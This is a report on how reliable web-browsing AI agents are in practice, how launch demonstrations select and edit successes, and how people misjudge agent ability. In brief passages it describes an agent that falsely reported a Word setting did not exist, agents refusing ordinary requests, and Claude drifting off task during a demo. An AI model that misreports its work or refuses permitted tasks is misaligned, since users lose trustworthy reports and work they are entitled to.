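| 78.7% (Navigator on Online-Mind2Web) | 49–79% | 9–79% |
| 97.0% (Browser Use Cloud on Online-Mind2Web) | 91–97% | 74–97% |

Trying each task only once can't narrow these wide ranges. An agent with a 79 percent success rate could be nearly useless for a task it has to get right ten times in a row, or it could always succeed on about four-fifths of its tasks. In the second case, a user could find out which tasks the agent handles and give it only those.

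Repeated runs are rare in live-site tests. All 22 entries in HAL's ranking for Online-Mind2Web come from one run each, and Zhang and colleagues say that cost limited how often they could repeat ClawBench. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same recorded agent runs, and the agents' scores had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points. This measures the judge's consistency rather than how much the agents' performance varies between runs.

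A 100-step run of Opus 4.6 on Odysseys takes about half an hour and costs $2.50. Running each of the 200 tasks ten times would cost about $5,000 and take 1,000 hours of computer time, though many tasks could run in parallel.

The timing of repeated tests on a live site also affects what they measure. Ten attempts in one afternoon would mostly measure how consistent the agent is. One attempt a week for ten weeks would be closer to how people use an agent for a regular booking, but if the eighth attempt failed, the researchers would have to work out whether the agent or the website had behaved differently.

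## What is observed when agents are used in practice

Starting in November 2025, the web consultancy MERJ tested several models on 100 pages it had built for the purpose, and then on real websites. Its software recorded each step, whether the intended change took place, and where the attempt went wrong (Zecchini, 2026, *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*). MERJ chose the tasks itself, so this is a field test rather than a record of what ordinary users ask for.

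### Pages that agents misread

In one test, MERJ gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels, which are descriptions in a page's code for screen readers. When asked to save a document, one agent clicked "Cancel" first in 25 of 25 runs. Its error rate on this page was therefore almost certainly above 85 percent, and it failed without any change to the page.

Few sites mislabel their buttons that badly. More commonly, a developer builds a button from a generic page element. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* explains that an agent reading the DOM may not recognise such an element as a button, while an agent working from a screenshot can see the button but not what it does.

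Zecchini attributes "a large and commercially important subset" of failures to defects in a page's structure, names, states and feedback. These defects also cause trouble for people who use screen readers. MERJ sells web consultancy, so it benefits if companies decide to fix these defects.

AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, has the same commercial interest but ran a more direct test, with 1,560 attempts on six websites. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports that task completion on the site with the most accessibility problems rose from 31 to 96 percent after repairs. A typical site would probably gain less. Minor defects are very common, though. *We scanned 40 EU online shops* (Scandiary, 2026) reports at least one automatically detectable accessibility violation in 34 of the 36 shops that the scanner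 could finish scanning.

Other companies blame changing pages more. TollBit's *Agent Sites white paper* lists pop-ups, elements that load late and shifting page structure among the common problems on retail sites. Agents were 26 to 30 percent faster on simplified versions of three shops. But these versions differ from the originals in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from shifting pages. TinyFish's *Between complete and correct* quotes the complaint that sites like LinkedIn "change the way the website works all the time", which is plausible but isn't backed by a count.

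Agents change too. Zecchini warns that an agent may pass a test today that it failed in December, and that a new model may introduce a failure the old one didn't have. The 25 clicks on "Cancel" are therefore evidence about only one version of one agent. If a company tests its checkout once and leaves the page unchanged for a year, agents' success rate on it can still rise or fall.

### Sites that block agents

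An agent may also fail because the site blocks it. In August 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News tried to cancel a phone subscription with ChatGPT's browser mode. The user liked the feature but said it was "fully banned by Cloudflare", a company whose software protects websites from bots. The complaint appears in The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026), a collection of one week's forum posts.

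tianpan.co's *Browser Agents in Production* (2026) describes how this kind of protection works. The software combines several signals into a trust score, then lets the visitor in, presents a challenge or blocks the request. Some of the signals come from behaviour. People move the cursor along smooth curves, pause and sometimes backtrack. Agents tend to move it in straight lines at a constant speed and click with millisecond precision. They can therefore fail the check even when the page has loaded properly, and a model that reads pages better would still fail it if it moved the cursor in the same way.

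There is little data on how often sites block agents. Four of the 40 shops in Scandiary's test returned only a bot-protection page, but Scandiary picked the shops by hand and used an automated scanner, which a site may treat differently from an agent running in a user's own browser with that user's cookies. If one site in ten blocked an agent that completes 90 percent of tasks everywhere else, its overall success rate would fall to 81 percent. Online-Mind2Web leaves out heavily protected sites, so its scores don't reflect most of this loss.

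### Logins, approvals and refusals

Sometimes an agent stops because it needs something from the user. Quantum Metric, which sells website analytics, lists login walls, store pickers and buttons that depend on scripts as places where agents fail without anyone noticing. The user may only need to sign in to get the agent past a login wall, but the agent should be able to operate a store picker itself.

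Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, leaves the final decision to spend money to a person (Radochia, 2026, *I tried Meta Muse for a week*). Someone who asks it to order groceries in the evening and misses the approval request will have no groceries the next day, even though the agent worked as its developers intended. Websites can also ask for confirmation, and web.dev advises developers that they can do this before a sensitive action such as a purchase.

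Other products may not ask for confirmation at all. IT Brief UK reports that the company Decodo reviewed 35 tools that document multi-step tasks and found that 51 percent documented no confirmation step before irreversible actions. Seventeen of the 35 could run while the user was away, and seven of those had no documented confirmation step. Some tools may ask for confirmation without documenting it, so these counts of tools without a confirmation step are upper limits.

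Completion rates are hard to compare across products because some tools ask for approval and others don't. A tool that never asks will finish more orders overnight than one that does, including more wrong orders. ClawBench, which counts an unsubmitted form as a failure, would score the first tool higher.

Agents may also refuse ordinary requests. The AI Downside's collection includes complaints about this, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is in everyday browsing. A refusal usually comes from the model's training or the developer's rules, so an update to either can remove it even if the website stays the same.

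Misreading and refusing can look alike to the user. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set custom margins in Microsoft Word. The agent missed the setting and reported that no such option existed. A user who trusted that answer would blame Word.

### Finished tasks with the wrong result

Another Hacker News user asked ChatGPT to search for a used MacBook Pro. It kept ignoring the user's requirements, and sometimes recommended a model at a certain price without linking to a listing. The user couldn't use the results, even though no site had blocked ChatGPT and it hadn't refused the task.

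An agent can understand a page and still take the wrong action, even when the page is very simple. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence* describes a test on *quotes.toscrape.com*, a practice website where a successful login replaces the "Login" link with "Logout". An agent using the open model Llama-3.3-70B entered the username and password, pressed the button, and correctly noted that the "Logout" link meant the login had worked. Then it clicked the link and logged itself out. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and current ones are much less likely to do this.

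Sometimes an agent gets poor results partly because the request leaves out details it could hardly infer. Radochia asked Muse to search eBay twice a day for the best deals on vintage electronics. The first list contained items in poor condition or of the wrong kind. He then told Muse to include only items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, sort by newest, and show only fixed-price listings. After that, he writes, it "worked perfectly".

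Website owners usually can't supply the missing data on failures. As Zecchini points out, a person who can't get a button to work may complain to the company, but an agent doesn't. If an agent retries a form eleven times, the site's statistics may show one visitor making repeated attempts.

### What reviewers and companies report

Radochia's review is favourable. The eBay search saved him about half an hour each evening, and Muse found an important email he had missed. But he doesn't say how many tasks he tried or how many succeeded, and he was still unsure about letting an AI make purchases, so the review is weak evidence of how Muse handles a checkout.

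The email task may not have tested web automation either. Zecchini distinguishes agents that operate a site through a browser from those that exchange data with it through an API. Radochia had connected his Gmail account to Muse, so Muse probably received the messages directly. If so, it never had to find a button or wait for a page to load, and its success is not evidence that it can cope with changing websites.

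Other early reviews are useful mainly as descriptions of the products. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found after a few days that there was very little to learn before using Muse. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, used OpenAI's personal agent "more and more" in the days after its launch. That is a good sign, since people tend to abandon tools that keep failing, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

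Even an expert can find it hard to tell which tool an agent used to complete a task. In February 2026, the developer Willison (2026) had Claude add percentage labels to a chart on a live web page, and Claude took a screenshot to check the result. According to its record of the session, Claude had switched to the browser tool Playwright, which confused Willison, who didn't think he had set it up. A reader who wanted to repeat the test couldn't be sure which browser tool to use.

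Visa had AI agents shop for products such as televisions and laptops, and they failed nearly half the time, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest. This failure rate combines all the causes above, so it doesn't show how many purchases failed because pages changed.

The companies' own figures mostly concern popularity. *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that Muse topped Apple's App Store. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within six weeks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成*. People can set up an agent in a few minutes without it completing any task. Meta does not appear to have published how many tasks users gave Muse, or how many it finished.

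Records of real use can make tests more realistic. ShellBench, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million real interactions with agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5 percent of them. The tasks involve emails, receipts and spreadsheets as well as bookings, so this isn't a success rate for websites.

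### A count of real requests

Kodandaram and colleagues came closer to measuring everyday use. For three weeks, eight blind people used an agent for their ordinary computer work, and the software recorded all 1,258 of their commands. Four reviewers judged each attempt. GPT-5, the model the participants used, completed 52.5 percent of the commands. On another 34 percent, it completed an average of 68 percent of the necessary steps before going wrong.

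The participants used desktop programs such as Word and Excel, not websites, so the study provides only limited evidence about web pages. The comparison is still useful because Word's menus don't usually move during use and there is no bot protection to block the agent. Even under these conditions, GPT-5 failed to complete almost half of the commands.

In 147 of the 597 unsuccessful attempts, the agent tried actions that didn't fit what was on the screen, such as looking for a control under the wrong tab. In 128, it didn't find a control that it could reach only through another menu. (An attempt can belong to both groups.) Newer models would probably do better, but these failures involved controls that hadn't moved.

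Even this study couldn't record the tasks that people chose not to try. In interviews, some participants said they had avoided using the agent for tasks involving banking, passwords and personal documents. Some also stopped giving it certain kinds of task after it repeatedly failed at similar ones. For instance, some didn't try advanced formatting in OneNote because the agent had struggled with it in Word.

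An agent's success rate can rise without any improvement in the agent if users stop giving it the tasks it usually fails. Suppose a user delegates ten tasks each week, and the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on five of them and 10 percent of the time on the other five. Its average success rate is 50 percent. If the user then stops delegating the five tasks that usually fail, the average rises to 90 percent. A company that published its completion rate after a few months would mostly be reporting on the tasks that users still delegated.

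Complaints are biased in the opposite direction, toward failure. If people are ten times as likely to post about a failure as about a success, failures will make up 53 percent of the posts about an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The AI Downside exists to document problems with AI, and that week it drew posts only from Hacker News because it couldn't read Reddit or X. Its examples show that Cloudflare has stopped at least one person's agent from cancelling a subscription, but not how often this happens.

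## How demonstrations are chosen and edited, and what one success shows

Companies' launch videos tend to make web agents look better than they are, whereas forum complaints make them look worse. The videos mislead partly through *cherry-picking*, which means showing selected results without saying how many others there were. But a video can mislead even if the company made only one recording, because the company chose the task, the website and how much help the agent got.

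### What the presenter controls

Suppose a company wants to film its agent booking a restaurant table. It can pick a restaurant with a simple booking form, and check the day before that the page still works and the table is free. Before filming, an employee can log in, close the cookie notice and find out which wording of the request works best. The company can then record as many takes as it likes, choose one, cut the pauses and speed up the rest before publishing it.

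Each choice in that video removes a cause of failure that a customer might face, even though nothing in it is fake. For example, the customer may want a table for nine at a restaurant whose booking calendar is awkward to use, on an evening when seven o'clock is already booked.

Choosing a stable page helps a generated script even more than it helps an agent. In Kluge and Stocco's comparison, selectors broke far less often on Fidelity's homepage than on Netflix's. A script demonstrated on Fidelity's homepage would probably still run four months later, while one demonstrated on Netflix's might need repair first.

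A company can't edit a live demonstration or pick the best of several takes, but it can still rehearse beforehand and drop any task that goes badly.

### Launches of web agents, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model could do many time-consuming everyday tasks faster than the user. Its launch page illustrates this with clips and times. According to a footnote, the clips are "edited excerpts" and the times are from the actual demonstration runs. The footnote doesn't give the number of runs or explain how OpenAI chose the tasks.

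Without the number of runs, viewers can't judge the claim about speed. If each run takes four minutes and half of them fail, a success takes eight minutes on average, plus the time the user needs to notice the failures. Editing the recording is reasonable. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes for each task in OSWorld 2.0, and few people would watch that uncut.

Anthropic was unusually open about failed takes when it launched computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording during one demonstration, losing all the footage. In another, it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Viewers can learn from these anecdotes that some takes failed, but not how many.

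The same announcement described Claude's computer use as "slow and often error-prone". It also gave Claude's success rate on OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, as 14.9 percent. People usually score 70 to 75 percent on OSWorld. The announcement warned that Claude could miss brief notifications because it saw the screen as a series of screenshots. Someone planning to use Claude on changing pages would have learned more from that warning than from a recording of a successful run.

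When OpenAI launched its agent Operator in January 2025, it said it was collaborating with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable and other companies (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). OpenAI does not say that any of them changed their websites for Operator, but a partner has less reason than other companies to block it. A successful order on a partner's site is therefore weaker evidence that Operator would work on sites with no such arrangement.

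The tasks were also easy. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) notes that all the demonstrations involved things that were already easy to do without an agent, such as getting concert tickets and grocery deliveries. The demonstrations aren't dishonest for that reason, since people really do these tasks. But a task that is easy for a person often has few steps and a well-designed page, which also make it easier for an agent.

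Operator also prompted the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and whenever it got stuck. These handoffs are sensible for safety, but a person may have done several of the steps in a finished order, and a viewer needs to know which ones.

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. In the launch livestream, the agent helped a guest prepare for a wedding in Hawaii. Sherwood News reported that it took about 18 minutes, including a pause to ask the user a question, and found a $1,500 tuxedo and a hotel costing $4,600 for five nights. In a separate demonstration for *Wired*, the agent spent almost an hour ordering cupcakes. Isa Fulford, the project's research lead, still thought this was easier than doing it in person. That is reasonable for a task the user can leave running, but a one-minute clip of the order would give a poor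 idea of the wait.

The launch video also contained visible mistakes. When the presenters asked for a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium, the agent produced a map with a stop in the Gulf of Mexico, which one presenter called a "cool looking map". Landymore adds in *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* that the game times appeared to be wrong and that the presenters generally didn't comment on such errors. A viewer who didn't check the stops could easily have counted this as a success. The newer models that Jang and colleagues tested also failed at this kind of task.

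### Ten attempts at each prompt

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published alongside Operator, describes the model behind the product. It is much more useful than a demonstration because it lists eight prompts and how many times the agent succeeded in ten attempts at each.

| Task | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Compare three kinds of bear on Britannica | 10 |
| Create a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
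| Make a playlist of 1990s songs on Spotify | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall on Tagvenue, with hints | 8 |
| Type and format text in an online HTML editor | 4 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle on Redfin | 3 |

The agent succeeded at least three times with every prompt, so OpenAI could have made eight videos of successful runs. The videos of Britannica and Redfin would have looked equally convincing, although the agent failed seven times out of ten on Redfin.

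Both concert-hall prompts asked for a hall for 150 people with parking and wheelchair access, at less than £90 an hour. The more successful prompt also said when the booking should end and told the agent to check the site's filters. If these hints made no difference, a gap of at least five successes would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the result suggests but does not prove that the hints helped. A viewer who saw only the more successful prompt could not know that a slightly vaguer request might usually fail.

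Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 74 percent of the time would still succeed in all ten attempts in about one of every twenty such tests. The average of 57 successes in 80 attempts means little, because OpenAI picked these prompts to illustrate both the agent's strengths and its weaknesses.

### Two older disputes

Two earlier demonstrations caused more controversy than any of these. Neither was mainly about operating websites, but both show how a recording can misrepresent the task itself.

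For a video released in December 2023, Google gave its model Gemini still images and typed prompts, but the video made Gemini seem to watch a person's hands and answer spoken questions immediately. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's explanation of its methods, shows how some prompts helped the model. For a game of rock, paper, scissors, the model received three photographs of a hand and the words "Hint: it's a game." For a trick in which a ball moves between three cups, it received an explanation of the positions and two worked examples. Chen also admits that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right".

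The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Viewers who expanded the description could read that Google had reduced delays and shortened answers, and could follow a link to Chen's explanation. These notices disclosed the cuts but not the still images or the typing.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Genuine responses don't resolve the complaint, because viewers thought they were watching the model follow live video and speech, which is a different task from answering a typed question about three photographs.

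The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later opened an inquiry into the video. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only with the explanation. The watchdog closed the case without ruling on whether the video was misleading.

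Google's 2024 demonstrations of its Project Astra assistant (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) were each filmed in "one continuous take, in real-time", according to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*. This rules out hidden cuts, but it doesn't show how many takes Google recorded.

The other dispute concerned Devin, a programming agent that can also use a browser. Cognition launched it in March 2024 as the "world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". One video showed Devin completing a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing models on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention the instructions.

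Critics also noticed that Cognition had apparently found the job by searching for "road damage", and that one of the errors Devin fixed was in a file it had written. *80 Level* accepts that companies often choose favourable examples for advertising. Changing the request is more serious, because Devin then succeeded at a different job from the client's.

Cognition had also reported that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the real software problems in a benchmark. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, later found a similar rate in their own work at the research company Answer.AI. Of the 20 tasks they gave Devin, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. In one failed task, they asked Devin to build a Playwright scraper to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, and it got stuck trying to parse the HTML.

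The testers' first two tasks for Devin both succeeded. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of this would have been only 1.6 percent (3/20 × 2/19). The testers may have started with easier tasks, although they could find no pattern that predicted which ones would work. Someone who stopped after those two tasks could have truthfully reported that Devin had never failed, and even after all 20, they could have made a video of the three impressive successes and left out the other 17 tasks.

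### What ten takes can hide

If a company records ten independent takes of an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time, as Operator did in the trials on Redfin, it has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one success to show. The chance that all ten takes fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Even with an agent that succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the company has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

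A series of clips is hardly more reassuring than a single one. If the company films five tasks, takes up to ten attempts at each, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, it has an 87 percent chance of getting a successful clip of every task. A customer who tried each task once would have a 0.24 percent chance of succeeding at all five.

These figures hold only if the takes are independent. If the agent always succeeds on 30 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, ten takes of one task are no better than one. But the company can still try ten different tasks, with the same 97 percent chance that at least one works, and show only a success.

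A customer can also retry, but has to recognise which attempt was right. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 41.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, when it answered each question once. Its score rose to only 44.4 percent when it made up to eight attempts and submitted the answer in which it was most confident.

OpenAI also defines a score called oracle@64, which uses the correct answers to pick the best of 64 attempts at each task. The company says this measures "upper-bound potential". Someone choosing the best of ten takes for a video does much the same, because they can check which take worked before publishing it.

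### How much one success should change an estimate

A viewer who sees one success should raise their estimate of the agent's success rate, but how much depends on how the company chose the recording. Let *p* be the agent's success rate on the task shown. Suppose the viewer initially considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The average of these values is 0.50.

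To update this estimate, the viewer gives each value of *p* a weight equal to the probability of what they saw, and takes the weighted average. If the company made one recording and would have published it whatever happened, the probability of seeing a success is *p*. The new average is

∫p · p dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, or 0.67,

where each integral runs from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the company made ten recordings and would have published a success if it had one. The viewer learns only that at least one take succeeded, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The new average is

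∫p[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] dp / ∫[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] dp.

The lower integral is 1 − 1/11, or 10/11. The upper one is 1/2 minus the integral of p(1 − p)¹⁰. Replacing 1 − p with q turns that last integral into ∫(q¹⁰ − q¹¹) dq, which is 1/11 − 1/12, or 1/132. The result is

(1/2 − 1/132) / (10/11) = (65/132) × (11/10) = 13/24, or 0.54.

One unselected success raises the estimated success rate by 17 points, compared with only 4 points for a success picked from ten takes. For *n* takes, the estimate is (n + 3) / (2n + 4), which approaches the starting estimate of 0.50 as *n* grows. If the company would have kept filming until something worked, the viewer learns only that the success rate isn't zero.

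The table adds some cases in which the company discloses more.

| What the viewer learns | Average estimate of the success rate | Chance that the rate is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 50% |
| The only take succeeded | 0.67 | 25% |
| At least one of three takes succeeded | 0.60 | 35% |
| At least one of ten takes succeeded | 0.54 | 45% |
| Exactly three of ten takes succeeded | 0.33 | 89% |
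| The first success came on the tenth take | 0.17 | 99% |
| All ten takes succeeded | 0.92 | Less than 0.1% |

In each of the last four rows, a company records ten takes and can show one successful clip. The clip could look identical in all four cases, but the estimates range from 0.17 to 0.92 once the viewer knows how the other nine takes went.

The uniform prior is convenient but unrealistic. A viewer who already knows how the agent performs on similar tasks should start from that knowledge instead. Whatever the prior, a success selected from several takes should raise the estimate less than an unselected one. The estimate also applies only to the recorded task, on that page and with that amount of help, so it gives no direct information about a site with a different calendar.

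### What a demonstration does prove

One genuine success proves that a task is possible, however many takes the company recorded, because an agent that could never do the task would fail every take. This matters when the audience doubts that a system can do something at all, as many people reasonably did when Claude first moved a cursor. Hidden help undermines this proof, because the agent may have done only part of the task.

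A low success rate can also be good enough. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time needs an average of 3.3 attempts per success. That may be acceptable when the user can quickly check the result and failed attempts do no harm, such as when the agent is searching for a used laptop rather than buying one.

Supporters can also argue that early demonstrations show what agents will soon do reliably. Benchmark scores offer some support for this. The best reported result on Online-Mind2Web rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 97 percent in March 2026, although different judges graded the two results. People who dismissed Operator because it often failed would have badly underestimated what web agents could do a year later.

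Devin's later history supports the same conclusion. Anthropic says that Cognition, which makes Devin and uses Anthropic's models, has deployed its agents at organisations including Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army. The claim comes from marketing material that gives no success rate, but large organisations probably wouldn't keep paying for a tool that failed 14 times out of 20.

The forecast has been less accurate for purchases, which were a prominent part of Operator's launch. In 2026, the best model on ClawBench failed about two-thirds of the tasks, and the agents in Visa's shopping test failed nearly half the time. By these measures, ordering was still unreliable more than a year after companies first demonstrated it, though GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better on ClawBench.

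The rise in scores also doesn't prove that demonstrations are good forecasts. Agents improved on many tasks that no company had shown in a video, so a viewer could have predicted much of the progress by assuming that models would keep getting better. A fair test would compare progress on the tasks in every agent demonstration from 2024 and early 2025 with progress on similar tasks that companies didn't demonstrate. Counting only the demonstrations that later came true would overstate how well demonstrations predict progress.

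Repeated measurements show the pace of progress better than demonstrations do. Anthropic reported a success rate of 14.9 percent on OSWorld in October 2024, and OpenAI reported 38.1 percent three months later. A video of one successful run from each date wouldn't have shown that the rate had more than doubled.

### What a demonstration should disclose

The most important disclosure is the success rate for the exact prompt used in the demonstration, over a number of attempts that the company fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company can stop at its first success, discard the failed sessions before it, and report "one out of one". The company should also explain how it judged whether a run succeeded, since the agent's own report may be wrong.

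Viewers need to know how the company chose the task and the site, including how many others it tried and dropped. Ten successes out of ten could come from the easiest of 50 tasks it tried. It also helps to know whether the website's owner is a partner of the company and whether the company spread the runs over several weeks, during which the page could have changed.

Help includes hints in the prompt, logging in beforehand, closing pop-ups and any step where a person took over. For edits, Kelley Drye advises companies to clearly disclose anything that could exaggerate performance. The Gemini video shows why a notice behind a "more" button isn't enough. A clock in the corner of the video would be a simple way to show where the company cut or sped up the recording.

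For the restaurant booking, all of this fits into a short caption:

> We tried 12 restaurants and chose this one because its form was the simplest. The agent booked the right table in 14 of 20 attempts spread over four weeks, and we checked every booking with the restaurant. This recording shows the sixth attempt, cut from nine minutes to one. An employee logged in and closed the cookie notice before the agent started.

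Twenty attempts would still leave a margin of error of about 20 points around the 70 percent success rate, but a customer could see that the agent fails fairly often even on an easy form. Collecting such figures need not be a large project, since OpenAI's table for Operator took 80 runs.

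## How people judge ability from examples

Someone who has watched an agent book a restaurant table still has to guess whether it could book a dentist's appointment on another site. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied such guesses, but their main experiments used chatbots, a diagram generator and scripted assistants, so the results apply to web agents only by analogy.

### From one answer to the next

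In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalization function* for how people use one observed answer to form beliefs about answers to other questions. They measured it with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of test on subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

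For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs. BERT predicted that people revise their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the estimated belief that it will. Before rescaling, each answer scores

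yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where α sets how heavily wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A value of 99 suits one who has to be 99 percent sure.

GPT-4, the strongest model, scored highest for the first user, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for the small model Alpaca. For the cautious user, GPT-4 scored the lowest of the models, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

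The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures therefore mean that people would give a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60 percent chance of being right. The models differ by about one point, based on 500 sampled pairs, and that difference could easily be chance. The data better support the simpler reading that people find it hard to predict which answers will be wrong, and that a stronger model doesn't make this easier. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

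A better agent can even have a lower success rate in use. Suppose a customer regularly books at ten restaurants, five with drop-down menus and five with calendars. Agent A can operate only the menus. The customer sees it fail at a calendar and then uses it only for the five restaurants with menus, where it succeeds every time. Agent B can also operate two of the calendars. The customer happens to see it succeed at one of these and trusts it with all ten restaurants, but it fails at three. Agent B can book at two more restaurants than Agent A, but its success rate is 70% rather than 100%.

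### Why experience with people misleads

A person who can book a flight on one airline's website can book one on most others. The sites look different, but they all require a date, a destination and a name, and a person who understands what to enter rarely gets stuck on the layout. Watching someone book one flight is therefore good evidence that they can use another airline's site.

An agent's success can depend on details a viewer never sees, such as whether the buttons in a booking calendar have labels in the page's code. Accessibility defects like those in AudioEye's test are often invisible to people who don't use a screen reader. Two booking pages can therefore look equally easy in a video even when the agent can operate only one of them.

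*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem for chatbots, where a small change in wording or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't tell where it is reliable.

People seem to be better at judging other people than at judging language models. In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues had participants predict how humans and language models would answer chemistry and logic questions. When participants were confident that a person would answer correctly, they were usually right, and their accuracy rose with their confidence. Their confidence predicted the language models' performance less consistently. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this result is suggestive at best.

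In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems people do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people 67 percent, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found difficult. Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and another 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. As problems got harder for people, predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person, when they should not have fallen at all. Participants also lowered their estimates of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

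*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

How hard a task is for people predicts a web agent's performance better than it predicted performance in the mathematics experiment. Operator succeeded about twice as often on the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web as on the hard ones, which take a person more steps. A viewer who expects an agent to do worse on a long, fiddly booking will usually be right. Difficulty for people is much less useful for comparing two bookings of the same length on different sites.

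### Learning from repeated results

These errors can persist even after much experience. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

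About half the participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and talked like a chatbot. At the end, 34 percent of them gave it everything, and 55 percent chose the best policy. The researchers presented the AI to the rest as a neutral black box. Only 15 percent of these participants gave it everything, and 73 percent chose the best policy.

Overusing the AI was a fairly small mistake in this case. In the final round of 20 problems, the best policy would solve 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI got every problem and 10.1 if people did. A web agent that books the wrong evening can do more damage than a wrong answer on a mathematics test, so overusing one could be a more serious mistake.

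In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how fast people learn how accurate an assistant is. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, for ten rounds each. The researchers scripted it to be right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

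Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 90 percent accuracy would therefore start the next task 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task with an estimate of 30 percent.

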